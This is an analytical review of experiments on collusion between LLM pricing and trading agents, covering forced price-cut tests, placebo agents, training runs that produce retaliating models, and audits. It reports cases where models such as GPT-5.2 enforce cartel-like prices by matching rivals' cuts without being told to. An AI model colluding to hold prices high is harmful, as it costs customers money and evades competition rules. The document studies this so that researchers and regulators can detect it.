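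## Do high prices show that the agents are colluding?

High prices have at least three possible explanations. An agent may keep its price up because its rival would punish a cut. It may follow a fixed rule, such as charging twice its cost, that happens to put the price above the competitive level. Or it may misjudge the market and miss a lower price that would earn more. Only the first is collusion, although customers pay the same in all three cases.

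Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in the ordinary movement of prices and in what the agents wrote. In October 2026, Tran and Yu looked for it directly by forcing one agent to cheat and watching how the other responded, as Calvano and colleagues had done with Q-learners. Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning to find out which kinds of training produce agents that punish.

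### Four tests

In their main test, Tran and Yu make a full copy of a market that has been running for a while, including the price history, the agents' notes and the random numbers that will shape the agents' later replies. They force one agent in the copy to change its price for a single period, then let both versions run on. Apart from some noise, any difference between the two versions comes from the forced change.

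In their example, both firms charge 1.81. In the copy, one of them cuts its price by 10 percent, to 1.63. If the other firm charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, a response of 1 per unit.

The copies sometimes behave differently even when the researchers force no change. Models that the researchers ran on their own machines behaved identically in 94 to 98 percent of calls, but models they reached through OpenAI's service did so in only 23 to 45 percent. This makes results from OpenAI's models noisier but does not bias them.

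The other three tests help to interpret the response:

- **Placebos** are agents that have no reason to punish, such as an agent told that only the current period's profit counts. If a placebo reaches the same prices or reacts in the same way, fear of punishment is a poor explanation for either.
- **Changes of scale** multiply every price and cost by ten, as if the shop had switched currencies. The economics stay the same, so firms in equilibrium, collusive or not, would charge ten times as much. An agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost charges 1.50 in the original market, close to the Nash price of 1.47. In the new currency it charges 10.50, when the Nash price is 14.73.
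- **Known punishers** show whether the main test can detect punishment at all. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one period at the Nash price. It responded by 1.72 per unit, and the cut lost money. Q-learners, which had learned to punish without instructions, responded by 1.30.

### Why a selfish rival also lowers its price

A response above zero does not prove punishment. A firm that cares only about today's profit sets its margin to μ/(1 − *q*), where *q* is its share of buyers. When a competitor cuts its price, the firm loses buyers, so *q* falls and the best margin falls with it. For a small cut by firm *j*, firm *i*'s most profitable price drops by

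$$\frac{q_i\,q_j}{1-q_i}$$

per unit of the cut. At the Nash price both shares are 47.1 percent, which gives 0.42.

The same logic applies when a rival cuts its price from 1.81 to 1.63. The most profitable reply falls from 1.618 to 1.541, so a firm with no interest in punishing its rival would lower its own price by nearly 8 cents after the 18-cent cut, or about 0.43 cents for each cent of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu put this baseline at 0.29 to 0.44 cents, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. They count a response as punishment only if it is clearly above the baseline.

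The baseline, in which a model is told to ignore future profit, weakens the regression evidence for punishment. In Fish and colleagues' regression, GPT-4 had a coefficient of 0.103 on its rival's last price. Tran and Yu gave gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the same kind of prompt with the baseline instruction added. Its coefficient was 0.21, about twice GPT-4's, even though a model that ignores future profit has no reason to punish its rival.

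The cheater's profit is also a poor guide to whether the rival is punishing it. If an agent cuts its price by 10 percent from 1.81 for one period, it gains 18 percent of a period's Nash profit if the rival ignores the cut and loses 24 percent if the rival matches it for one period. If the rival instead makes the adjustment most profitable for itself, the cheater breaks even, so ordinary self-interest can remove the reward for undercutting. At prices like these, the size of the rival's response is better evidence of punishment than the cheater's loss.

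### Habits that look like cartels

Tran and Yu tested nine models as pricing agents without training them, and only GPT-5.2 punished.

Several of the others would have looked like successful colluders if judged only by their prices. Two Qwen3-32B agents had a price index of 0.96, which means they charged almost exactly the monopoly price, and they earned 39 percent more than the Nash profit. When the researchers multiplied all prices by ten, the index fell to 0.25. The index for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, fell from 0.85 to −0.09. These agents seem to have anchored on numbers that looked reasonable in the original currency.

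Qwen3-32B's results also show why the placebos matter. When its rival made the most profitable price cut, the model lowered its own price by 0.51 for each unit of that cut, significantly more than a selfish firm would. But the placebo version, which was told to ignore the future, lowered its price by 0.48 per unit, so the extra response does not seem to depend on a goal of protecting later profits.

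The same problem was worse in the trading market, where informed traders collude by placing smaller orders. The right order size depends on the volume of random trading by others, which hides the informed traders' orders and reduces their effect on the price. When that volume quadruples, informed traders should order four times as much. Two Qwen3-8B traders barely changed their orders, moving from 0.80 to 0.93 units per unit of the asset's value. The collusion index, which is 0 for competition and 1 for a cartel, therefore rose from −5.10 to 1.37. A researcher who tested only one volume would have reported ruinous competition at the lower volume or a cartel at the higher one.

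LLM traders showed no sign of punishing deviations unless they were told to. Of 140 tests on traders without that instruction, each based on many forced deviations, only two found a response significantly above zero, and chance alone would produce about three. Qwen3-8B traders did not respond to any forced deviation even when they could send each other messages. About four-fifths of the messages the researchers analysed proposed acting together, but none threatened the other trader.

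### GPT-5.2 matches price cuts

Tran and Yu tested GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, using the profit prompt of Fish and colleagues with its two files of notes. They ran eight markets of 100 periods each, scored the last 50 periods, and then forced three 10 percent price cuts in each market. For each unit of the forced cut, the other agent lowered its price by 1.01 on average, compared with 0.37 for a selfish firm. The placebo agent, which was told to consider only the current period, lowered its price by 0.45, close to its own baseline of 0.40.

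Many of the agents had written this rule into their plans, one of them as "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". The rule resembles a shop's promise to match any lower price, because a competitor that cuts its price wins extra customers for only one period.

But an agent that matches cuts does not necessarily reach a profitable price:

| Market | Price index | Profit relative to Nash | Pattern |
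|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.18 | Still falling |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.15 | Low |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.61 | Stable above the monopoly price |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.47 | Cartel-like |
| 5 | 0.23 | 1.18 | Low |
| 6 | 1.68 | 1.29 | Firms far apart |
| 7 | 2.32 | 0.71 | Still falling |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.50 | Cartel-like |

Full monopoly profit is 1.51 times the Nash profit, so profits in markets 4 and 8 came very close to the monopoly level. In market 3, matching helped hold prices at a level that was bad for both firms and for their customers.

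Tran and Yu returned to the two cartel-like markets and forced six more price cuts in each. The rival matched every cut in full, and the firm that cut its price lost an average of 28 percent of a period's Nash profit in one market and 41 percent in the other. This is the best direct evidence so far that LLM agents can enforce a high price without being told to, but it comes from only two markets, which Tran and Yu chose after seeing the results.

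They also restarted market 4, where both firms charged 1.81, and changed only the sentence about the goal, so that future profit no longer counted. The agent still had the plan to match cuts, but it now responded by 0.40, about what a selfish firm would do. This check used four cuts in a single market. In general, agents' written reasoning doesn't reliably predict what they will do.

### Two studies of the same model

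Two studies that tested GPT-5.2 disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Fish and colleagues say their results confirm that LLM agents reach supracompetitive prices, whereas Tran and Yu conclude that GPT-5.2 rarely reaches a cartel.

| | Fish and colleagues | Tran and Yu |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for GPT-5.2 | Profit prompt | Profit prompt |
| Markets | 21 | 8 |
| Periods per market | 300 | 100 |
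| Average price | 1.79 | About 2.03 |
| Profit relative to Nash | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Main measure | Price and profit above Nash | Stable cartel-like prices and response to a forced cut |

The two studies' profit figures are compatible. The second study covered only eight markets, which were very different from each other, so its 95 percent interval is wide. It runs from 0.87 to 1.41, which includes the first study's 1.22. It also includes 1, so Tran and Yu cannot rule out that their agents earned no more than competing firms would.

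The shorter runs may explain the higher average price. GPT-5.2 tends to start with high prices and lower them slowly. Prices in two of the eight markets were still falling when the runs ended, so it is unknown where they would have settled by period 300.

The teams seem to disagree mostly because they use different standards. The average price was above the Nash level in all eight markets, so all eight are supracompetitive by Fish and colleagues' definition, but only two are cartel-like by the stricter standard. The forced price cuts also support part of the original argument, because GPT-5.2 retaliates when a rival undercuts it. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so their results do not show that it retaliated too.

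### Two pairs with the same prices

The training experiments produced the clearest case of identical prices with different causes. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with GRPO. The training program plays the same game eight times, calculates the profit that followed each reply, and makes replies with above-average profit for the group more likely. Profits in later periods also count, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the model can in principle learn that punishing a rival is profitable.

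The model trained against one of three opponents. One was a copy of itself, and another played tit-for-tat, always charging what the model had charged the period before. The third was a cheater that charged the monopoly price but, from the third period on, undercut that price by 10 to 25 percent about half the time. After training, the researchers paired each model with a copy of itself and forced a 10 percent price cut.

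| Opponent in training | Price with a copy | Profit relative to Nash | Response to the cut | Cheater's gain, in Nash profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater (first run) | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Training against a copy of itself taught the model to set its price at its cost plus 0.50 and ignore its rival. Cutting its price lost the model money only because prices were already close to the Nash level.

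The last two pairs both charged twice their cost in nearly every period, so nobody could distinguish them by their prices or profits. A regression would not help either, because the prices hardly vary. But the model trained against tit-for-tat had only learned not to undercut. It had never faced an opponent that undercut first, and when its copy cut the price, the model kept charging 2.00 and lost customers. The model trained against the cheater had learned to copy its rival's last price, which made the cut unprofitable.

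When Tran and Yu put one firm of each type in the same market, both again charged 2.00. The forced price cuts showed that the cheater-trained firm was enforcing that price. The other firm lost 0.49 of a period's Nash profit when it undercut the cheater-trained firm, whereas the cheater-trained firm gained 0.40 when it undercut the other.

The enforcement is unreliable. Of nine runs against the cheater, each with different random numbers, seven produced pairs that kept prices high. A 10 percent price cut lost money in only four of those seven, twice by a narrow margin. In the other two runs, the copies pushed each other's prices down to cost or below. Enforcement therefore worked in four of nine runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent.

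The GRPO pairs that enforced high prices also left small cuts unpunished. A price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price of 1.925, so both firms would earn more if both charged slightly less, and a rival that copies a small cut does little harm. In the first run, cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable even though the other firm matched them, while cuts of 20 percent lost money. A 10 percent cut gains 0.395 of a period's Nash profit immediately and loses 0.434 in the next period if the rival copies it, so one round of copying deters it only if the discount factor is above 0.91.

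These agents learned to copy prices because copying was a profitable way to deal with a cheater. The same rule then supported high prices when they faced copies of themselves, though no one had trained them to maintain a cartel. Competing firms that bought the same trained model could end up charging high prices in this way without intending to.

### Why training misses the price war

Over a 16-period game, the model would have earned about 5 percent more by answering every cheat with a price war than by copying the cheater, even though a war cost 27 percent of a period's Nash profit. Tran and Yu had programmed the cheater to stop cheating for ten periods if the model answered with a price war, which meant charging at least 0.1 less than both the Nash price and the cheater's own price. The model did not learn this strategy in any of the nine runs.

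The model hardly ever tried a war, so training had little chance to reinforce one. In each run, it fought between 5 and 23 wars in about 40,000 replies to a cheat. GRPO can only strengthen replies that the model already produces, and when all eight games in a group contain the same reply, it has no alternative to compare that reply with. The delay before a war's benefit arrived was not the obstacle, since the researchers calculated that a war fought early in a game would have scored about one period's Nash profit more than copying, and training would have rewarded it strongly.

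A model can easily discover copying by chance because its rival's last price is in the prompt, but a price war requires a price that the prompt doesn't contain. To test how strongly the models follow numbers they can see, Tran and Yu added a line giving 1.34, a price low enough for a price war, as a reference price. Of 19 trained Qwen3-0.6B models, 16 opened at exactly 1.34 in at least 97 percent of their games. They charged it before anyone had cheated, so the line had changed their opening price without teaching them to punish cheating.

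Q-learners try prices at random, so they do not depend on what a language model is inclined to say. In 49 of 50 runs against the same cheater, they learned to fight price wars regularly, but they had about thirty times as much experience as GRPO. When their experience was closer to GRPO's, they fought any price wars in only one of 50 runs.

The researchers then replaced one in ten of the model's replies to cheating with a price war and rewarded the model as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the model learned to start price wars and eventually did so in 30 to 58 percent of the replies it chose. When the researchers still forced the wars but excluded them from training, the model learned nothing from them.

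Even then, in three of the four runs, the models fought price wars only in situations like those they had practised, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a game. Their copies settled at a price of 2.00, where they matched a 10 percent cut once, and the cut was profitable. Only one run produced a pair that made every tested cut unprofitable.

These results concern models of up to four billion parameters that trained for at most a few hundred rounds, and larger models might explore more. Size alone does not seem to make models retaliate, since untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters responded to a rival's cheating with a price war at most 1.5 percent of the time. However, GPT-5.2 retaliated without any training in the pricing game, so these results may not generalise to other models.

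### Does the cause matter to buyers?

Keppo and colleagues defend judging agents by their prices. They argue that high prices harm consumers however they arise, and that authorities judge human executives by their conduct because they cannot verify what the executives are thinking either. They call measuring outcomes the only feasible diagnostic for now, since nobody can fully explain how an LLM arrives at a price.

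They are right about the harm, since a customer who pays 2.00 is no better off if the seller would have tolerated a price cut. The argument about feasibility is weaker, because forcing a price cut also tests conduct, and it requires only a copy of the agent and its market, not access to the model's inner workings. An authority may not be able to get such a copy. Tran and Yu accept that it might have to build a replica of the market or compare similar markets instead, with less precise results.

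Keppo and colleagues also identify genuine collusion by whether prices converge and are above the Nash level. The pair of firms trained against tit-for-tat meets both criteria, because both firms charge the same price, 36 percent above the Nash level. Yet either firm could undercut the other and keep the gain.

The cause of high prices matters most for whether they last. A firm with a better pricing tool can bring prices down by undercutting if the other agents keep them high out of habit, but it has a reason not to if those agents would punish it. The cause may matter less for the choice of remedy than it does with human cartels, because changing one sentence of the prompt also stopped GPT-5.2 from retaliating.

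### Audits based on regret

A regulator could also ask whether a firm was passing up profit. A firm's regret is the extra profit it would have earned by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed exactly as they were. Over *T* periods, the simplest version is

$$R_i = \max_{p'} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\pi_i(p',p_{j,t})-\pi_i(p_{i,t},p_{j,t})\right]$$

Two firms that always charge the Nash price have no regret. If both always charge the monopoly price, each has a regret of 0.074 per period, which is what the best undercut would have added to its profit.

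*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit based on this idea. It uses a stricter measure, calibrated regret, which is based on whether, for each price the seller charged, another price would have done better in the same periods. A seller passes if its data show that it priced nearly as well as it could have in the market it faced. The seller has to keep data good enough to show this, which may mean occasionally trying other prices.

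The audit has practical advantages over a forced price cut. Nobody has to copy the agent or interfere with the market, and the regulator does not have to know the Nash price. However, the regulator needs the firm's costs and a reliable estimate of what the firm would have sold at other prices.

But regret excludes retaliation by design, because it holds the rivals' prices fixed. The two trained pairs at 2.00 have the same regret, nearly half of a period's Nash profit, although only one of them punishes price cuts. An agent that overcharges by mistake would also fail the audit, so the audit cannot show whether anyone is enforcing a cartel. It works better as a rule of behaviour that requires each firm to compete for today's customers, though Breyer's objection to such orders would apply here too.

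### High prices without threats

High prices can also arise without threats or mistakes, as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows with a model. One seller first adopts a learning algorithm that guarantees low regret over time. A second seller then chooses a pricing policy to suit that algorithm. Prices end up close to monopoly levels, even when the second seller is limited to policies that never react to the first one's prices and so cannot make threats.

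Price leadership in the standard logit market is a milder version of this. If a rival always charges 1.64, a low-regret learner gradually learns to charge about 1.55, its most profitable reply. The rival could earn 7 percent more in any one period by cutting its price to about 1.50, but the learner would then lower its price too. Neither firm has threatened the other or misread the market.

The methods for detecting collusion give different answers here. The learner passes a regret audit, but its rival fails. After a forced price cut, the learner would lower its price only as far as is in its own interest, so Tran and Yu's method would detect no punishment. Yet prices are plainly above the competitive level. Lee's markets with Gemini and DeepSeek sellers resemble this arrangement at least as much as they resemble a cartel.

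## What else is weak in how these experiments are designed?

Apart from the question of punishment, the experiments have weaknesses that limit what they can show about real markets. The main designs compare as follows:

| Study | Market | Models | Agents | Periods | Runs | Messages | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Price-setting, linear demand | GPT-4 | 2 | 1,000 or more | 1 full run with messages | With and without | Nash and monopoly |
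| Fish and colleagues | Price-setting, logit demand | GPT-4, later GPT-5.2 | 2 | 300 | 21 per prompt | No | Nash and monopoly |
| Garra | Price-setting, logit demand | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 300 | 21 per prompt | No | Nash and monopoly |
| Keppo and colleagues | Price-setting, logit demand | DeepSeek-R1 (32B), GPT-5-mini | 2–5 | Up to 1,000 | 10 per condition, 5 for GPT-5-mini | No | Two-firm Nash price, even for 3–5 sellers |
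| *Who Leads and Who Collects* | Price-setting, logit demand | Cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek | 4 | 200 | 20 per combination | No | Four-firm Nash and monopoly |
| Tran and Yu (pricing, untrained) | Price-setting, logit demand | GPT-5.2, smaller open models | 2 | 60–150 | 8 for GPT-5.2, up to 40 for others | No | Nash, monopoly and a selfish rival's response |
| Lin and colleagues | Cournot, two products | GPT-4o, six others in a later version | 2 | 50 | 10 for GPT-4o, 5 per setting for GPT-4.1 | No | Nash and monopoly |
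| Agrawal and colleagues | Double auction | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 sellers, 5 buyers | 30 | 10 with messages, 10 without | With and without | Midpoint of $90 |
| Andon Labs | Vending machines | Varies by round | 3 or 4 | A simulated year | 5 in June 2026 | Yes | None |
| Shi, Zhang and Yang | Checking each other's work | Ten models | 2 | 10 | 50 task sequences | Yes | A written rule |

Few experiments both let agents exchange messages and have a good benchmark. Han and colleagues did both, but completed only one full run with messages. There is therefore little evidence on whether agents that agree on a price can hold it above a known competitive level, although the law covers this kind of collusion most clearly.

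Five of the studies use the same logit market, but their agents see different amounts of history. Fish and colleagues and Keppo and colleagues show each agent up to 100 past periods, while *Who Leads and Who Collects* shows only 20. If their results for four sellers differ, the cause could be the model, the amount of history or the rule for ending a run.

In a later version of their paper, Lin and colleagues measure consumer surplus as well as specialisation, which fixes the main weakness of the original. In one run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the market completely, and customers got 73 percent of the surplus they would have had under Nash competition, so the division harmed them. Full monopoly would have left them with 67 percent.

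The researchers also reduced the cost difference between the products to one dollar. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm would then make about 35 units of its cheaper product and 33 of the other. In the run they show, the agents still divided the market, which efficient production cannot explain. However, each of these results comes from a single run that the researchers chose as an illustration.

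### Few independent runs

Tran and Yu found cartel-like prices in 2 of 8 markets with GPT-5.2. An exact 95 percent confidence interval shows which true rates are compatible with that count. Its lower limit is the rate at which eight markets would produce two or more cartels only 2.5 percent of the time. Its upper limit is the rate at which they would produce two or fewer equally rarely:

$$\sum_{k=2}^{8}\binom{8}{k}p_L^{k}(1-p_L)^{8-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{8}{k}p_U^{k}(1-p_U)^{8-k}=0.025$$

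The interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 3 to 65 percent, so the model might reach cartel-like prices in one market in thirty or in most of them. The interval for the 4 of 9 training runs that produced enforcement is about as wide. If the team had found cartel-like prices in 20 of 80 markets, the interval would run from about 16 to 36 percent.

Taking more measurements in each market does not make up for having few markets. Tran and Yu forced 24 price cuts of 10 percent, but only in eight markets, and cuts in the same market are not independent. When they counted each market once, the rival's response to these cuts was still clearly larger than a selfish firm's, but their other test, which forced the most profitable cut, no longer gave a clear result. Lin and colleagues tested significance by resampling blocks of seven rounds from within a run. This can show that one pair of agents departed from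 the Nash level, but not how often other pairs would.

Time and expense are common reasons for having few runs. Keppo and colleagues report that a full run of 1,000 periods took two to three days on their own machines. But experiments on hosted models can be inexpensive. All of Tran and Yu's work with GPT-5.2, including the forced price cuts, cost $109, so ten times as much work would cost about $1,100.

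An experiment with only a few runs can overstate or understate collusion. Across the literature, such experiments probably overstate it, because researchers are more likely to write up striking collusion than a market without any.

### Wording, units and other numbers in the prompt

Fish and colleagues' two prompts differed in emphasis, but wording can matter even when the content stays the same. Tran and Yu described the trading market to a single Qwen3-8B trader in four ways. The most profitable order was 0.50 units per unit of the asset's value, but the trader ordered 0.66 with the original wording and 1.32 with a terse version.

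When random trading increased, however, the trader raised its orders far too little with all four prompts. A price or quantity from one prompt is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than a comparison that holds under several wordings.

Fish and colleagues anticipated that the currency unit might matter. They multiplied prices and costs by 1, 3.2 or 10, with seven runs at each scale, then converted the results back before averaging them. This keeps one convenient number from determining the average, but averaging can still hide differences between the scales. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, six of the seven price indices for open models changed. They ran GPT-5.2 only at the original prices, so they did not test whether its cartel-like markets depend on the scale.

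Agents may also copy numbers from the prompt, as most of Tran and Yu's trained models did with a reference price. The price ceiling in Fish and colleagues' prompt could have a similar influence. When Tran and Yu reproduced that prompt, they drew a new ceiling for each market, between 1.5 and 2.5 times the monopoly price, so that no single number could affect every run.

One study also tested whether a model could compete at all. An agent faced a rival that always charged the monopoly price, even when undercut, so the agent's most profitable price was 1.66. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b found this price. Qwen3-32B earned only 68 percent of the available profit, often because it matched its rival's price. Without this check, researchers can mistake poor pricing for restraint and overstate collusion.

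Wording and units can shift prices in either direction unpredictably, since the same tendency can put a price above the monopoly level in one currency and below the Nash level in another. Researchers could spread their runs across several prompts and units instead of repeating one version. Four wordings, three units and seven runs of each combination would make 84 markets, enough to narrow the overall estimate and show how much it depends on the prompt.

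### Models that other researchers cannot rerun

Most of these experiments send their prompts to a developer's computers, and the same prompt can get different replies. When Tran and Yu ran identical copies of markets through OpenAI's service, the copies often diverged. Researchers have limited control over this variation. Lee could not make GPT-5 less random because the service accepts only one setting for temperature, which controls how varied a model's replies are. Enough runs will average out this kind of variation.

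A change in the model itself is harder to handle. Developers often offer both dated versions of a model, which stay fixed, and a general name, which they can later point to a newer version. Tran and Yu used the general names in eleven early runs with two small GPT-5.4 models. Agrawal and colleagues used dated versions of both their models, which is better, but nobody can repeat such a run once the developer withdraws that version.

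Results from one version of a model may not hold for the next, as Affonso found with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Older results could overstate or understate how much current products would collude.

Keppo and colleagues addressed this by using an open model that anyone can download and keep. But results from open models may be less relevant to firms, which may prefer larger hosted models. Tran and Yu's small open models behaved very differently from GPT-5.2. The best solution is to run both kinds and publish every prompt and reply. More teams should also repeat their experiments on newer models, as Fish and colleagues did after two years.

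### What the models know about economics and experiments

Many papers have used the standard logit market, so its monopoly price of about 1.92 may be in a model's training data. An agent that recognised the market could then charge that price from memory. It could not do this in a real shop, so the experiment would overstate collusion.

Several designs make this less likely. Fish and colleagues did not show the agent the demand curve, and when they multiplied prices by 3.2, the monopoly price became 6.16, a much less familiar number. Lin and colleagues chose a less common game and their own parameters partly to avoid memorised answers. Agrawal and colleagues did not tell the agents which metal they were trading, so that the models could not rely on real prices. Researchers could check directly by changing product quality and differentiation, which moves the Nash and monopoly prices, and seeing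 whether the agents' prices move with them.

Keppo and colleagues note that language models learn from textbooks on competition and may draw on them without being asked. A pricing agent in a real firm would have the same general knowledge of economics, so an experiment that removed it would be less realistic.

Agents may also recognise that they are in an experiment. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tells each agent that it manages "Firm A" in a "game" of unknown length. Agrawal and colleagues tried to make their auction more realistic by setting it at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and calling the rounds "hours". An agent that suspects a simulation might collude more freely because no customer can be hurt, or it might behave better because it thinks somebody is testing it, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

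Researchers could test this by describing the same market to some agents as a game and to others as a live business. They could also look for signs of suspicion in the agents' reasoning, but they would have to check any automated search against human readers' labels. Tran and Yu asked two people to label 100 notes that a language model had already labelled. The model caught every mention of punishment that either person found, but only 37 percent of the cases where an agent tried to work out its rival's behaviour.

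### Markets that are too simple

The number of sellers is fixed in the standard market, so high prices cannot attract a new competitor. Suppose two firms both charge the monopoly price of 1.925, and a third enters with the same cost and quality. If the first two don't react, the newcomer's most profitable price under the logit formula is about 1.59. At that price it would win 58 percent of buyers and earn 0.34 per period, while the profit of each of the other firms would fall from 0.34 to 0.14. That is less than the 0.22 they would have earned by competing with each other. Experiments that leave out entry therefore tend to overstate how long high prices would last, at least where entry is cheap.

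Keeping each firm's cost per unit constant probably has the same effect. In the experiments, a firm that sees a price cut knows that its own cost has not changed, and has little reason to think that its rival's has. In a real market, the rival may have found a cheaper supplier, so the firm risks starting a pointless price war if it retaliates and letting a cheater go unpunished if it doesn't. Fish and colleagues added small random changes in demand, and Tian let buyers' sensitivity to price drift, but neither varied costs over time.

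Most of the markets also use a formula to simulate buyers. These buyers can switch sellers or buy nothing, but they can't bargain, wait for a better offer or organise against a price rise. Agrawal and colleagues used LLM agents as buyers, and many of them refused the sellers' high prices. Passive buyers probably make collusion look more profitable than it would be in a real market.

Most pricing studies don't let agents send each other messages, which can make them understate collusion. Fish and colleagues suggest that collusion might be stronger in real markets because agents could find other ways to communicate, and they cite the Andon Labs cartel as an example. A simple market can therefore overstate tacit collusion while missing explicit collusion. Researchers could address both problems by adding entry by new firms, costs that change and a message channel to the standard market, one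 at a time.

### Short runs

Three hundred periods would last about ten months if a firm changed its price daily, but only 25 hours if it did so every five minutes. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one fixed length.

Stopping an experiment early can overstate collusion if agents start with high prices and lower them slowly, as GPT-5.2 did in Tran and Yu's experiment. It can also understate collusion if agents need time to learn to cooperate. In Han and colleagues' run with messages, prices were still rising after several hundred rounds. Agents that are told when the game will end have another reason to cheat, so they would probably collude less than agents in an open-ended deployment.

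Lin and colleagues hid the number of rounds from their agents, and Lee told agents that the length was unknown. Lee also kept every run going after prices had converged, which would reveal any late changes up to period 200. A longer test could end at a random time and vary how much history the agents see, since a firm that keeps an agent for years will have to decide what the agent should remember.

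### No evidence from deployed agents

In January 2026, Keppo and colleagues wrote that LLM pricing was too recent to have produced large-scale public data. They mention Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a Claude model set prices in a small real shop. The project shows that an LLM can do the job, but one shop cannot show how rival agents would price against each other.

The closest broad evidence is a study by Adams and colleagues, which Fish and colleagues cite. It found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. The study covers AI pricing in general, not just LLMs. Markups can also rise because a firm predicts demand better, so the finding is not evidence of collusion between LLM agents.

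Firms also have a reason to keep such data private. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients to "not disclose publicly any information about pricing algorithms or pricing tools". Researchers studying real prices may have to infer which firms use LLM agents, as the team studying German petrol stations did for earlier pricing software. A competition authority or online marketplace could get better evidence by matching prices to the dates when sellers adopted an agent, and comparing sellers whose rivals also had one with sellers whose rivals did not. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether the laboratory results overstate or understate collusion in practice.

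### What a convincing experiment would report

Tran and Yu recommend several checks, including forced price cuts, changes of unit and agents that have no reason to collude. Their forced cuts used about as many model calls as the main experiment, so a team can expect its costs to roughly double. At a minimum, a convincing pricing experiment would report:

- the result of every run, with confidence intervals that treat each market as one observation;
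- prices, profits and consumer surplus, compared with the Nash and monopoly levels for the actual number of sellers;
- results for several wordings and at least two currency units, shown separately;
- the exact model version, settings and dates, with all prompts and replies, and a repeat on an open model;
- whether the model can find the best price against a rival that never retaliates;
- the response to a forced price cut, compared with that of an agent told to ignore future profit;
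- the full path of prices, from runs that continue well after prices stop drifting and have no announced end;
- for any claim about real markets, at least one version with entry, changing costs or active buyers.

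## Why has the subject had less systematic study than reinforcement learning?

Papers on collusion between LLM agents are no longer scarce, and at least four appeared in October 2026 alone. The research is still less systematic than the work on reinforcement learning, but only in some respects. Some of the usual explanations for this difference hold up better than others.

### From one paper to four in a month

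The dates below are those of the first version where it is known.

| Date | Work | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Han and colleagues | GPT-4 sellers with and without messages |
| January 2024 | Fish and colleagues | Pricing without messages |
| 2024 | Wu and colleagues | The 2023 comparison with more runs |
| October 2024 | Lin and colleagues | Market division |
| July 2025 | Agrawal and colleagues | Auctions with messages and oversight |
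| September 2025 | Keppo and colleagues | Agents that differ from each other |
| January 2026 | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Written bans and sanctions |
| February 2026 | *Colosseum* | Auditing teams of agents |
| September 2026 | Garra | Replication of the GPT-4 pricing experiment |
| September 2026 | Shi, Zhang and Yang | Agents that check each other's work |
| October 2026 | *Who Leads and Who Collects* | Models from four companies in one market |
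| October 2026 | Tran and Yu | Forced price cuts |
| October 2026 | Bichler and colleagues | The information that agents receive |
| October 2026 | Cahyono | Collusion after the reward ends |

Three experimental papers date from 2024 and at least a dozen from 2026, including those by Tian and by Deshpande and Jacobson.

Research on older pricing algorithms began long before research on LLM agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues trace it to 1999, when Greenwald and Kephart were studying software that searches for goods and reprices them automatically. By 2003, Kutschinski and colleagues had put learning agents into repeated competition. Lee's literature review in *Who Leads and Who Collects* names ten studies of learning algorithms published between 2005 and 2024. Although Lee's list is selective, it suggests that papers on LLM agents are now appearing faster than papers on Q-learning did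 for most of that period.

### Few papers or scattered ones?

If each team builds its own market, tests one model and moves on, the literature can grow quickly without becoming systematic, and many papers may establish little more than a few would.

LLM researchers have mostly avoided the problem of incompatible markets because economists had already built a market they could use. At least seven teams have put LLM agents into the logit market of Calvano and colleagues. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reused the two-product market of Lin and colleagues, and two other teams have reused the checking game of Shi, Zhang and Yang. *EconEvals* (2025) turned the pricing experiment of Fish and colleagues into a standard test with three scores, which measure how collusively a model prices, how well it finds the best price when it has no competitor, and how consistent the collusion score is from run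 to run. Researchers can therefore check whether a model that charges high prices is also bad at pricing.

Replications are much rarer than in reinforcement learning. Garra repeated the main pricing experiment with its original prompts and found a weaker effect in a different model. Another attempt is easy to miss because it is in an appendix to Cahyono's paper on a different game. Cahyono ran the auction of Agrawal and colleagues with GPT-6-Luna agents, giving the sellers a message channel and the chief executive's demand for better margins. In the original experiment, sellers under those conditions traded at about $96, above the competitive price of $90. Only one of Cahyono's five sessions reached that level, at $97.13. The other four traded between $86.68 and $90.50, even though all five sellers in each session asked the same price every round.

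Five sessions with a different model suggest that the $96 price may depend on the model, but they don't refute the original result. Cahyono describes them as a pilot that gave him no usable test of his own question, whether collusion persists. A reader who searched for replications by title would not find them.

The reinforcement-learning experiments have little more field support than the LLM experiments do. There is real field evidence on pricing software in general, including the German petrol stations, but it does not show Q-learners colluding in real markets. Lee's review cites Chen and colleagues, who found in 2016 that automatic repricing was widespread on Amazon, and Musolff, who found repricing patterns there consistent with tacit collusion. It also cites Brown and MacKay, who found that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology.

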